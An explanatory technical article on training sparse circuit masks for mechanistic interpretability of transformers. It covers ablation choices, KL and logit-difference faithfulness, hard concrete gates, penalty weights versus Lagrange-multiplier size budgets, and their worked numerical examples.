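# Sparsity and Faithfulness in Learned Circuit Masks: Penalties, Budgets, Schedules and Sweeps

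## Circuits, masks and the two quantities being traded

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, by examining and intervening on its internal parts. Much of the work concerns circuits, which are subsets of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers propose as an account of the model's behaviour on one narrow task. Researchers first found circuits by hand, one experiment at a time. A newer approach is to train a circuit mask, which is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, one per component or connection. Gradient descent adjusts each number towards "keep" or "remove" while the model's own weights stay frozen.

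A useful circuit is small, because a circuit containing most of the model explains very little. It is also faithful, meaning the output stays close to the full model's when everything outside the circuit is switched off. These aims conflict because most parts of a network contribute a little to most outputs, so removing more of them usually reduces faithfulness.

### The model as a graph

Language models such as GPT-2 are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Every component adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into a raw score, or logit, for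 each token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Because the stream is a sum, the input of any component can be written out term by term. Let y₀ be the initial token vectors and yⱼ the output of component j. Then component i computes

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

Each term in the bracket is a separate connection from an earlier component to component i. The model's computational graph has components as nodes and these connections as edges. It is directed and has no cycles. A head in layer 10 has a direct edge from every component in all earlier layers, so the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues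 (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, counted 3.87 million in CodeLlama-13B.

The number of edges depends on a model's layers and heads rather than its parameters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives about 10,000 edges for Pythia-1b and 81,000 for Pythia-410m, which has fewer parameters but more layers and heads. One percent of the edges is therefore about 100 edges in Pythia-1b and about 810 in Pythia-410m.

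Some methods select whole components instead of edges, so comparing them with edge-based methods requires a common unit. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, counts a component as all of its outgoing edges, and a single dimension of its output vector as the corresponding fraction of those edges. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) use the same count. This count penalizes circuits made of whole components, because each component adds many edges whether or not the task needs them.

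### What removing an edge means

Removing an edge means putting something else in place of the activation it carries. Researchers call this ablation, and three replacements are common.

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros. It is simple, but zero is an arbitrary point and can put the network into states it never reaches in normal use.
- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over a set of prompts. This erases whatever varies between the prompts and preserves whatever they share.
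- Resample ablation (also "interchange" or "counterfactual" ablation) puts in the value that the component takes on an altered prompt.

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". An altered prompt might keep the sentence but use three unrelated names. Removing the edge from component j to component i means feeding i the activation ỹⱼ from the altered prompt, while every other component still receives the original yⱼ. Ablating all of component j would instead change the input of everything downstream.

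Which edges belong to a circuit depends partly on the choice of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) shows this on a tiny transformer whose weights encode a known program, which computes the share of characters so far that are x's. One edge matters only because it carries the positions of the tokens. Zero ablation destroys the positions, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Resample ablation replaces them with identical positions from another prompt, so the edge can be left out. Both answers are valid, and the choice between them depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

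The same dependence shows up in real models. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small recovered 87% of the model's performance, using mean ablation of whole components. Miller and colleagues varied the ablation and got scores above 100% and below 0% for the same circuit, so a faithfulness score is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing the ablation method.

### The problem stated formally

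Bhaskar and colleagues write the search for a circuit C inside a full graph G as

minimise over C: E[ D( p_G(y | x) ‖ p_C(y | x, x̃) ) ], subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c

Here x is the original prompt and x̃ is its altered version. The full model's output distribution is p_G, the circuit's is p_C, and D measures the discrepancy between them. E is the average over the task's prompts. The sparsity, 1 − |C|/|G|, is the fraction of edges removed, and c is the lowest sparsity the researcher will accept.

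Without the constraint, keeping every edge makes D zero, which is a useless solution. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) adds a penalty on mask size for this reason.

With 32,000 edges there are 2 to the power 32,000 possible circuits, so nobody solves the problem by enumeration. The ACDC algorithm of Conmy and colleagues works greedily. It goes through the edges one at a time from the output back to the input, and deletes each edge whose removal raises D by less than a threshold. Mask training adjusts all the edges together. It gives each edge a gate zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1, and component i then receives from component j the mixture

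zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ

An edge is intact when its gate is 1 and fully ablated when its gate is 0. D changes smoothly with the gate between these values, as gradient descent requires.

### Measuring faithfulness

The usual choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p_G ‖ p_C) = Σ p_G(y) · log( p_G(y) / p_C(y) )

summed over every token y in the vocabulary. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. For a sense of scale, suppose the full model is certain of "Mary" and the circuit splits its probability evenly between "Mary" and "John". The divergence is then log 2, about 0.69, which is the level Bhaskar and colleagues use to mark a circuit that does no better than a random choice between the two names.

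The logit difference is a narrower measure, defined as the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Since it involves only two tokens, a circuit can preserve it exactly while moving probability to a third token, which would change the KL divergence.

A raw logit difference means little without a reference point, so Mueller and colleagues normalise it. With m for the logit difference,

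f = ( m(circuit) − m(empty circuit) ) / ( m(full model) − m(empty circuit) )

The empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and −2 for the empty circuit, which is negative because resample ablation in effect runs the model on the altered prompt. Then f = (3 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 5/6, or about 0.83. Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, which Miller and colleagues call "logit difference recovered", would give 0.75.

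A value of 0 means the circuit performs no better than the empty model, and 1 means it matches the full model. Values above 1 arise when the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer. A value of 1.2 is better than 1 if the aim is to find the components that help performance, but it counts as an error if the aim is to reproduce the model's whole algorithm. Mueller and colleagues use a separate area-under-curve score for each aim.

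Averaging can hide a circuit's errors on individual prompts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines faithfulness as the distance between model and circuit, averaged over examples, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel as they can in a ratio of average logit differences. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit matched the model on average but differed greatly from it on many individual prompts, with a few faithfulness scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

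### The hard concrete gate

Gradient descent can't train a gate that is strictly 0 or 1, because such a gate has no useful gradient. An ordinary smooth gate can be trained, but it never quite reaches 0, so every "removed" edge still passes a little of the original signal. The usual remedy is the hard concrete distribution, which *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017) introduced to prune a network's weights during training. It has one trainable number per gate, log α, and produces the gate in four steps.

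1. Draw uniform noise u between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid( (log u − log(1 − u) + log α) / β ), where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1 and the temperature β is 2/3.
3. Stretch s from the range (0, 1) to the range (−0.1, 1.1): s̄ = 1.2 s − 0.1.
4. Clip the result: z = min(1, max(0, s̄)).

When log α = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.3 gives s = 0.37 and a gate of 0.35. A draw of u = 0.05 gives s = 0.025, which stretches to −0.07 and clips to exactly 0, while a draw of u = 0.9 gives a gate of exactly 1. The stretch makes exact zeros and ones possible because it moves part of the distribution below 0 and above 1, and clipping then sets those values to 0 and 1.

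Once a draw lands on exactly 0 or 1, the clip passes no gradient for that draw. Other draws land in between and do pass one, so that the loss averaged over the noise still varies smoothly with log α. The size of the mask needs no sampling at all. A gate is non-zero whenever s exceeds 1/12, the point that the stretch maps to 0, and the probability of that has a closed form:

P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid( log α − β log(0.1/1.1) ) ≈ sigmoid( log α + 1.60 )

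Adding these probabilities over all edges gives the expected number of non-zero gates, known as the expected L₀. It is a smooth function of the log α values, so it can be used in a training loss. It counts edges regardless of the size of their gates, whereas an L₁ penalty adds up the gate values and so pushes every open gate toward zero.

Values of log α are not comparable between implementations. Bhaskar and colleagues print step 2 with only the noise multiplied by 2/3 and log α added afterwards. In that version, an edge with log α = −1 has a 0.89 probability of being non-zero, compared with 0.65 in the original.

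After training, the noisy gates have to be turned into a definite circuit. Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and set each gate to ẑ = min(1, max(0, 1.2 · sigmoid(log α) − 0.1)), while *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (Gallego-Posada, Ramirez et al., 2022) uses the median of each gate's distribution. Both methods can leave some gates between 0 and 1, so circuit researchers then round them to 0 or 1. An invented four-edge mask, using the original formulas and a threshold of 0.5, shows the effect of rounding.

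| Edge | log α | P(z ≠ 0) | Noise-free gate ẑ | After rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.99 | 1 | kept |
| B | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.65 | kept |
| C | −1 | 0.65 | 0.22 | removed |
| D | −4 | 0.08 | 0 | removed |

The expected size is 0.99 + 0.89 + 0.65 + 0.08 = 2.61 edges, but the rounded circuit has two. Edge C accounts for most of the gap, because its gate is usually open but rarely by much. Rounding also changes what the circuit computes. Edge B goes from passing 65% of the original activation to passing all of it, and C goes from 22% to none, so a faithful soft mask does not guarantee a faithful rounded circuit.

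Bhaskar and colleagues choose the threshold by taking the average of all the mask values as the fraction of edges to keep, then searching for the threshold that keeps that fraction. This threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. In the example the average is 0.47, or 1.87 edges out of four, which rounds to two, so the circuit is again A and B. A threshold of 0.2 would also have kept C. These discrepancies shrink as training drives the gates towards 0 or 1, so checking that the gates are close to those values is worthwhile.

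### The trade-off curve

A single run produces one circuit, with one size and one faithfulness score. Repeating the search at several settings produces a series of circuits, called a sweep. Plotting faithfulness against size for these circuits gives the trade-off curve. With KL on the vertical axis and the number of edges on the horizontal, the curve is at 0 on the far right, where the circuit is the whole model. As the circuits get smaller, KL typically stays low for a long stretch and then rises steeply towards the divergence of the empty circuit. The knee is the region where this steep rise begins.

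A circuit is on the Pareto frontier if no other circuit in the sweep is at least as good on both edge count and KL and better on one. For example, a circuit with 500 edges and a KL of 0.3 is off the frontier if another has 400 edges and a KL of 0.2. Conmy and colleagues plotted a frontier for a task in which a small model continues a repeated pattern. In their runs with zero ablation, every frontier point above 20 edges came from ACDC rather than the two rival methods. The frontier contains only circuits that a search has found, so a better search can move it.

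The formal problem above fixes the sparsity and accepts whatever divergence results. A researcher can instead fix a penalty λ per edge and minimise D + λ|C|, in which case the circuit's size and faithfulness are known only when training ends. Another option is to set a tolerance ε on the divergence and look for the smallest circuit that meets it. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls any circuit that meets the tolerance ε-faithful, and allows that two quite different circuits may both qualify. A third option is to run a full sweep and report the curve. All of these methods start from the same gates and much the same loss, but they can produce different circuits from the same model.

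## Setting a price per component: penalty weights

The simplest way to keep a circuit small is to charge for every edge in it. The training loss becomes

L(C) = D(C) + λ|C|

where D is the KL divergence, |C| is the number of edges kept, and λ is a number that the researcher fixes before training. Adding an edge raises the second term by λ, so it lowers the total only if it reduces D by more than λ. The penalty weight is therefore a price, in units of KL per edge. At λ = 0.001, an edge that reduces the divergence by 0.004 is worth its price and an edge that reduces it by 0.0002 is not.

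With a penalty weight λ, researchers don't have to guess the right circuit size in advance. At the same λ, tasks that rely on more useful edges get larger circuits. A fixed size would cut useful edges from the larger circuits or add useless edges to the smaller ones.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, interpret ACDC's threshold as a penalty weight, λ, on each component. They say ACDC usually needs a larger λ than their own gradient-based method to reach the same circuit size, because its search is less fine-grained. The same λ may therefore give circuits of quite different sizes with different algorithms.

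The value of an edge also depends on which other edges are present. Suppose four edges form a chain that lowers D by 0.1 when all four are present and does nothing if any is missing, and let λ be 0.03. Removing any one edge raises D by 0.1 and saves only 0.03 in penalty, so a search that tests one edge at a time keeps the whole chain. But the chain's total penalty is 0.12, so removing all four edges would lower the loss by 0.02. Redundant edges cause the opposite problem. If two edges carry the same information, removing either one alone leaves D unchanged, so each fails the test even when removing both would raise D sharply.

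### The push on a single mask

With hard concrete gates, the size term is the expected L₀, to which each gate contributes its probability p of being non-zero. The penalty therefore adds λp to the loss for each gate, and its gradient with respect to log α is

λ p (1 − p)

Gradient descent therefore pushes log α down by an amount proportional to this. For the four-edge mask invented earlier, the pushes are as follows.

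| Edge | log α | p | Push from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.99 | 0.010 λ |
| B | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.097 λ |
| C | −1 | 0.65 | 0.229 λ |
| D | −4 | 0.08 | 0.076 λ |

Edge C, whose gate is close to halfway open, gets about 23 times the push that edge A gets. Doubling λ doubles every entry in the last column but doesn't change the ratios. So a gate that starts wide open closes slowly at first, even if its edge contributes almost nothing.

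D pushes in the other direction for any edge that helps, and the gate either settles where the two balance or moves to one end of its range. Only the size of λ relative to D matters much. Adam, the optimiser most of this work uses, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so multiplying the whole loss by ten changes almost nothing.

### Sum or mean

Some implementations add up the size term over all edges and others take its average. Both call the coefficient λ, but with an average the price of one edge is λ divided by the total number of edges, |E|. Li and Janson count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small, and CodeLlama-13B has 3,872,820, which is 119 times as many. At λ = 1 with averaging, the price per edge is

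- GPT-2 Small: 1/32,491 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁵
- CodeLlama-13B: 1/3,872,820 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁷

With λ = 1, the penalty for keeping an edge that lowers D by 10⁻⁶ outweighs the reduction in D in GPT-2 Small but not in CodeLlama. To apply the same penalty per edge in both models, the researcher would have to raise λ to 119 for CodeLlama.

Summing instead makes the penalty for keeping a given fraction of edges grow with model size. If every edge adds 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ to the loss in both models, a circuit with 1% of the edges adds 0.01 in GPT-2 Small (325 edges) and 1.19 in CodeLlama (38,728 edges). The penalty would be barely noticeable in the small model but would dominate the loss in the large one. Summing makes sense if a task needs roughly the same number of edges in models of any size, and averaging if it needs roughly the same fraction. Which is more accurate probably varies by task, so there is no obvious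 default.

*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* averages its penalty over components. Its larger target models are Llama-3 3B, with 700 components, and Llama-3 8B, with 1,056. With the same λ for both, the penalty per component is about a third smaller in the 8B model. The penalty is L₁, so a half-open gate adds half as much to it as an open one.

### Circuits that no price selects

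A fixed penalty weight also has a weakness that tuning cannot remove. Suppose a model has three candidate circuits for a task, with 10, 20 and 40 edges and divergences of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. All three are on the Pareto frontier. The table gives the total loss, D + λ|C|, at three values of λ.

| Circuit | KL | λ = 0.02 | λ = 0.03 | λ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 edges | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
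| 20 edges | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 40 edges | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The 20-edge circuit never has the lowest loss. It beats the 10-edge circuit only if 0.8 + 20λ < 1.0 + 10λ, which means λ < 0.02. It beats the 40-edge circuit only if 0.8 + 20λ < 0.1 + 40λ, which means λ > 0.035. No λ satisfies both conditions. The best choice is 40 edges when λ is below 0.03 and 10 edges when it is above, with a tie at exactly 0.03. A researcher who raises λ in small steps will therefore see the circuit stay at 40 edges and then drop straight to 10.

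On a plot of KL against size, all points with the same total loss lie on a straight line with slope −λ. Minimising the loss means moving this line down as far as it can go while still touching a circuit. At that position it always touches a corner of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. A straight line drawn from the 10-edge circuit to the 40-edge circuit passes through a KL of 0.7 at 20 edges. The 20-edge circuit has a KL of 0.8, so it lies above that line, inside the hull, and no value of λ selects it.

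For any λ, either the 10-edge or the 40-edge circuit has a lower loss than the 20-edge circuit. Suppose we pick the 10-edge circuit two thirds of the time and the 40-edge circuit one third of the time. The average size is 20 edges and the average KL is 0.7, so the average loss is 0.7 + 20λ. This is below the 20-edge circuit's loss of 0.8 + 20λ. At least one of the two circuits must have a loss no higher than their average, so that circuit beats the 20-edge one.

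Gaps like this appear wherever added edges reduce KL by more as the circuit grows. In the example, going from 10 to 20 edges reduces KL by 0.02 per edge, while going from 20 to 40 reduces it by 0.035 per edge. Chains of edges that only work together produce this pattern. The gap can also include small circuits. If the empty circuit in the example had a KL of 1.2, the best choice would jump from 40 edges to none at λ = 0.0275, and no λ would select the 10-edge circuit either.

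In practice, gradient descent doesn't always find the circuit with the lowest loss, so it can stop at a 20-edge circuit. But whether it does depends on the starting point and the noise, and the researcher can't select that circuit by setting λ.

A different penalty can reach some of the missing circuits. With λ|C|² in place of λ|C| and λ = 0.0006, the three losses are 1.06, 1.04 and 1.06, so the 20-edge circuit has the lowest. This only works for λ between about 0.00058 and 0.00067, and finding that range requires knowing roughly where the circuit is.

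### From weights to edges

Mask training of this kind came into circuit research through subnetwork probing, which Steven Cao and colleagues introduced in 2021. They put hard concrete masks on a language model's individual weights and penalized the number of weights kept, to find a small subnetwork from which a simple classifier could still read linguistic information. Conmy and colleagues adapted the method in 2023 as an alternative to ACDC. They moved the masks from weights to whole components, dropped the classifier and trained on KL divergence. Each value of the penalty weight gives one circuit, and a range of values gives a curve to compare with ACDC's.

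Li and Janson's uniform gradient sampling applies the penalty to edges and uses a different gate. Each edge has a trainable probability θ of belonging to the circuit. In each training pass, its gate takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 with probability θ(1 − θ), and is otherwise exactly 0 or 1. Only the gates with intermediate values supply a gradient.

An even spread is the right choice because the average slope of the loss as a gate moves from 0 to 1 equals the loss at 1 minus the loss at 0. That difference is the full effect of adding the edge, which is what we need to compare with λ. Training therefore raises θ when the edge's estimated value exceeds λ and lowers it otherwise.

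The estimate is unbiased only if one gate is partly open at a time, but the method partly opens many at once and assumes that they interfere little. This assumption is weakest at the start, when every θ is 0.73 and so about a fifth of the 32,491 gates are partly open in each pass. It becomes more accurate as the probabilities move towards 0 and 1 and fewer gates are partly open.

The price itself also has a second part. Li and Janson want circuits that use few components as well as few edges, so they set the penalty to

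λ|C| + γλ Σ (n/2) · tanh(2k/n)

where the sum runs over components, n is the number of edges attached to a component, and k is the number of those edges in the circuit. Differentiating with respect to k gives the surcharge on one more edge at that component, γλ · sech²(2k/n). The factor sech² is 0.96 when the circuit uses a tenth of the component's edges, 0.42 when it uses half and 0.07 when it uses all of them. The first few edges at a component are expensive and later ones are close to the basic price, which encourages training to abandon barely used components.

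Li and Janson say that with γ = 0.5, the extra penalty on an edge is at most 50%. But the formula adds this extra penalty at both ends of the edge, so an edge between two nearly unused components gets almost double the penalty. They admit that earlier work gives little guidance on whether a small, densely connected circuit is easier to understand than a larger, thinly connected one. They prefer fewer components because researchers may eventually want to combine many circuits into an account of a whole model, and circuits that use fewer components would interact less.

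On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, uniform gradient sampling found a circuit of 385 edges, or 1.2% of the total, with a KL of 0.220 when the ablated values came from altered prompts. ACDC needed about twice as many edges to reach a comparable KL, and its best circuit of comparable size had about twice the KL. Uniform gradient sampling also beat ACDC at every circuit size on Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a sentence like "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year.

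The improvement from uniform gradient sampling seems to come from better gradients rather than from the penalty. Li and Janson ran the same penalty with hard concrete gates as a baseline, and it did worse. Many of its gates were still undecided after 10,000 training batches, while nearly all of the gates in uniform gradient sampling had settled. Li and Janson also compared this baseline with Bhaskar and colleagues' Edge Pruning, which uses the same kind of gate but steers towards a target sparsity. Edge Pruning did no better on either task. This suggests that replacing a penalty weight with a target sparsity does not by itself produce better circuits, though it is one comparison on a small model from 2019, by researchers promoting a third method.

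The experiments also show how much a price depends on the ablation method. For circuits of similar size on indirect object identification, Li and Janson report these divergences:

| What replaces a removed activation | KL |
|---|---|
| A constant trained to keep KL low ("optimal ablation") | 0.176 |
| Its value on an altered copy of the prompt | 0.191 |
| Its mean over prompts | 0.264 |
| Its value on an unrelated prompt | 1.779 |

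D is ten times larger in the last row than in the first. A value of λ that balances sparsity and faithfulness well under one ablation could be far too low or too high under another, so a published λ is of little use unless the paper also reports the ablation.

### Negative prices

Li and Janson point out that a larger circuit can have a higher KL than a smaller one inside it, because some edges work against the model's usual answer. Training would remove such an edge even at λ = 0, since keeping it raises the KL. A positive penalty weight also removes every edge that does nothing, so the final mask doesn't show which of the removed edges were harmful and which were idle.

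Causal Head Gating (2025) gets around this by training masks over attention heads with regularisation of both signs. One sign pushes gates closed, as usual, and the other pushes them open. A head that stays open when pushed closed must be helping with the task, a head that closes when pushed open must be interfering with it, and a head that follows the push in both cases is irrelevant. The regularisation has to be weak, because a strong enough push in either direction would override the task's effect on the gates.

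### Pricing blocks, heads and neurons together

A single price becomes harder to interpret when the masks cover parts of very different sizes. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, train hard concrete masks on whole attention and MLP blocks, on attention heads and on individual neurons, all in one run. For GPT-2 Small this comes to 55,465 mask parameters. Their loss is

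(1 − λ)(KL + task loss) + λ · size

where the task loss is zero once the right answer's logit beats the wrong answer's by a set margin. Dividing through by 1 − λ leaves the best circuit unchanged and shows that the effective price is λ/(1 − λ). Over the range they used, λ = 0.7 to 0.95, the price rises from 2.3 to 19.

The size term needs care because some types of component are far more numerous than others. GPT-2 Small has 12 MLP blocks containing 36,864 hidden neurons in total. A plain sum would penalize a block the same as one neuron, and the neurons would make up nearly all of the penalty. Haider and colleagues instead scale the penalty for each type to lie between 0 and 1 before combining the types. If the types are then weighted equally, one MLP block adds as much penalty as 3,072 hidden neurons, the number it contains.

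After training, they keep a gate if log α is above −1.60, the point where it has an even chance of being non-zero. In the four-edge example, this rule keeps edge C, which rounding at 0.5 removed. They also switch off everything inside a block whose own mask is off.

The results depend on the unit used for counting. The table compares their circuits in GPT-2 Small with those they obtained from Edge Pruning. In the pronoun task, the model must choose "he" or "she" to match a name.

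| Task | Method | Heads removed | MLP hidden neurons removed | Edges removed | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Node pruning | 76.4% | 73.6% | 93.7% | 0.466 |
| Indirect object | Edge Pruning | 43.1% | 0% | 94.8% | 0.169 |
| Pronouns | Node pruning | 77.8% | 91.1% | 94.7% | 0.337 |
| Pronouns | Edge Pruning | 72.2% | 0% | 98.9% | 0.070 |
| Greater-Than | Node pruning | 93.8% | 90.9% | 99.2% | 0.048 |
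| Greater-Than | Edge Pruning | 75.0% | 0% | 98.8% | 0.044 |

Node pruning finds circuits with far fewer neurons than Edge Pruning does, although Edge Pruning has no masks on neurons and so can't remove any without disconnecting a whole MLP. Edge Pruning finds circuits with fewer edges and much lower KL on two of the three tasks. The edge counts for node pruning are upper limits, because they assume that every surviving part connects to every other. When Haider and colleagues ran a further round of edge pruning on their circuits, the share of edges removed rose from 93.4% to 97.1% on indirect objects and from 95.2% to 98.8% on pronouns, with little change in KL. Each method does better on the type of component that its penalty counts, roughly as one should expect.

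In a sweep over λ, task performance held steady up to λ = 0.975 in GPT-2 and up to about 0.85 in Llama-3.2-1B, then fell sharply. These limits correspond to penalties per component of 39 and 5.7, a sevenfold difference, so a penalty that works for one model may not transfer to another. Within one model, the best value was fairly stable across tasks. The drop is sharp partly because the penalty rises quickly as λ nears 1. Moving λ from 0.975 to 0.99 raises it from 39 to 99.

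Haider and colleagues chose λ for each task and model from a few preliminary runs, which took little time because each run on GPT-2 finished in under six minutes. The search is more tedious for a larger model, or when a researcher wants a circuit of exactly 500 edges. The researcher has to guess a λ, train, count the edges, adjust λ and train again, and there may be no λ that gives exactly 500. Gallego-Posada and colleagues had the same problem when pruning ResNet image classifiers, and they replaced the penalty weight with a limit on size.

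## Fixing the size: budgets enforced by Lagrange multipliers

With a limit on size, the researcher states how large the circuit may be, and training adjusts the price per edge until the circuit fits. This is the constrained problem from the first section, with the limit stated as the fraction of edges kept:

minimise D(C) subject to |C|/|E| ≤ k

where the budget k is the largest fraction that the circuit may keep. A budget of 0.01 means 1% of the edges in any model, whereas the effect of a given λ depends on the model, the task and the ablation.

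The main practical argument for a budget is that it avoids the repeated training runs needed to find λ by trial and error. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, looked for the λ that would keep half the parameters of a small network. They halved the search interval after each attempt and needed seven full training runs to get within one percentage point of that target.

They also argue that a badly chosen λ gives the solution to a different problem, while a badly chosen step size gives a poor solution to the right one. To test this, they trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, as fixed penalty weights and as step sizes for an adjustable weight. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the average to 70%, and none of the fixed weights did. They admit that a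 finer grid might well have found a fixed weight that works.

### Descent on the masks, ascent on the multiplier

The standard way to solve the constrained problem is to fold the limit into the loss with a Lagrange multiplier, λ:

minimise over masks, maximise over λ ≥ 0: D(C) + λ(|C|/|E| − k)

When the circuit is over budget, the bracket is positive and increasing λ raises the loss without limit, so no oversized circuit can be the solution. When the circuit is under budget, the bracket is negative and the maximising λ is 0, which leaves only D. The solution is therefore the most faithful circuit within the budget.

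In practice the two sides take turns. The masks take an ordinary gradient step at the current λ, as they would with a fixed penalty. The multiplier then takes a step in the opposite sense, up the gradient, which is just the amount by which the circuit exceeds its budget:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(|C|/|E| − k))

Here η is the step size. With hard concrete gates, |C| is the expected L₀, which has an exact formula, so the update takes almost no computation. Suppose the budget is 10% of edges and η is 1, which is far larger than is used in practice but simplifies the arithmetic. Three updates with invented circuit sizes go as follows.

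| Update | Fraction of edges kept | Distance from budget | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | +0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 1.20 | 1.16 |

### Overshoot

After the third update, the circuit is already smaller than the budget requires, but λ has barely moved. It still includes all the earlier violations, so training keeps deleting edges. At 0.04 per update, λ would take another 29 updates to reach zero.

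Small budgets make this worse. A circuit can exceed a 1% budget by up to 99 percentage points but fall short by at most 1, so λ can rise up to 99 times as fast as it falls. Circuit researchers usually want budgets of a few percent, so they should expect more trouble than people who prune a network to half its size.

Overshoot matters because the aim is to satisfy the limit, not to minimise size. Suppose the budget is 500 edges, and one circuit has 480 edges and a KL of 0.20 while another has 200 edges and a KL of 0.21. The first is the better solution to the constrained problem, because both fit the budget and it is more faithful. With a fixed penalty of 0.001 per edge, the second would win, with a loss of 0.41 against 0.68. Many interpretability researchers would also prefer the second, but under a budget they can express that preference only by lowering the limit.

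As a remedy, Gallego-Posada and colleagues proposed the dual restart, which resets λ to 0 whenever the circuit is within budget. In the example, the third update would set λ to 0 instead of 1.16, and training would then reopen any edge that lowers D. Once the circuit is over budget again, λ increases from 0, so the size fluctuates slightly around the limit. Most of their runs finished within about one percentage point of the limit, and many landed almost exactly on it.

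Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, compared restarts with plain ascent and with a third rule. They pruned ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, with a separate 30% limit on each layer.

| Rule for λ | Layer densities relative to the limit (percentage points) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | −27.8 to −5.2 | 84.1% |
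| Ascent with dual restarts | 0.0 to +1.2 | 85.3% |
| PI control | −1.7 to +0.1 | 86.2% |

Plain ascent left some layers almost empty. PI control (proportional–integral, a standard method in engineering) adds a term for the change in the violation. Writing e for the distance from the budget, its simplest version is

λ ← λ + κᵢ e(now) + κₚ ( e(now) − e(before) )

so λ starts to fall as soon as the circuit is shrinking quickly, even if it is still too large. With both constants at 1, the same first update and the same sizes as in the earlier table, the second update leaves λ at 0.80 and the third cuts it to 0.32.

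Sohrabi and colleagues object to restarts because a noisy measurement can make a constraint look satisfied when it isn't, and so reset λ to zero by mistake. This is a small problem for a budget on edges, whose expected number has an exact formula, but it would be serious for a limit on KL, which researchers estimate from a batch of prompts. Even without noise, a restart can be a mistake if the budget binds, because the right λ is then positive and resetting it to zero discards the value that training had nearly found.

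### Oscillation

The three candidate circuits from the previous section, with 10, 20 and 40 edges and divergences of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, show a different problem. With a budget of 20 edges, the 20-edge circuit is the correct answer, but no value of λ gives it the lowest loss. The 40-edge circuit has the lowest loss when λ is below 0.03 per edge, and the 10-edge circuit has the lowest loss when λ is above 0.03. The 40-edge circuit is over budget, so λ rises, and the 10-edge circuit is under budget, so λ falls. If the masks always moved to the lowest loss, the circuit would switch between 40 and 10 edges indefinitely.

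Real masks move gradually, so a real run is messier than this. But Ramirez and colleagues find the same failure in a one-variable problem, where they minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. Plain ascent never settles on the answer, while a PI controller with a large enough κₚ reached it at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

They treat this controller as equivalent to an older method, the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a term in the squared distance from the constraint. That term is easy to check on the three circuits. With λ = 0.03 per edge and a weight of 0.002 on the squared distance from 20 edges, the losses are

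- 10 edges: 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9
- 20 edges: 0.8
- 40 edges: 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.5

so the 20-edge circuit wins, as it does for any weight above 0.001. The squared penalty in the previous section worked only in a narrow range that the researcher had to guess. This one is centred on a size that the researcher has already chosen.

### The 2022 experiments on image classifiers

Gallego-Posada and colleagues made the best-known comparison of budgets and penalties, using networks that were small for their time. In one test, they trained ResNet18, which has 11.3 million parameters, on TinyImageNet's 100,000 small training photographs. They put a hard concrete gate on each output channel of 16 convolutional layers and trained for 120 epochs, three times per setting. The table shows the share of gates left open when each layer had its own limit or its own penalty.

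| Limit per layer | Density reached | Penalty λ per layer | Density reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79.7% | 0.0001 | 87.8% |
| 65% | 65.3% | 0.001 | 86.9% |
| 50% | 50.4% | 0.01 | 78.8% |
| 35% | 35.4% | 0.1 | 35.9% |
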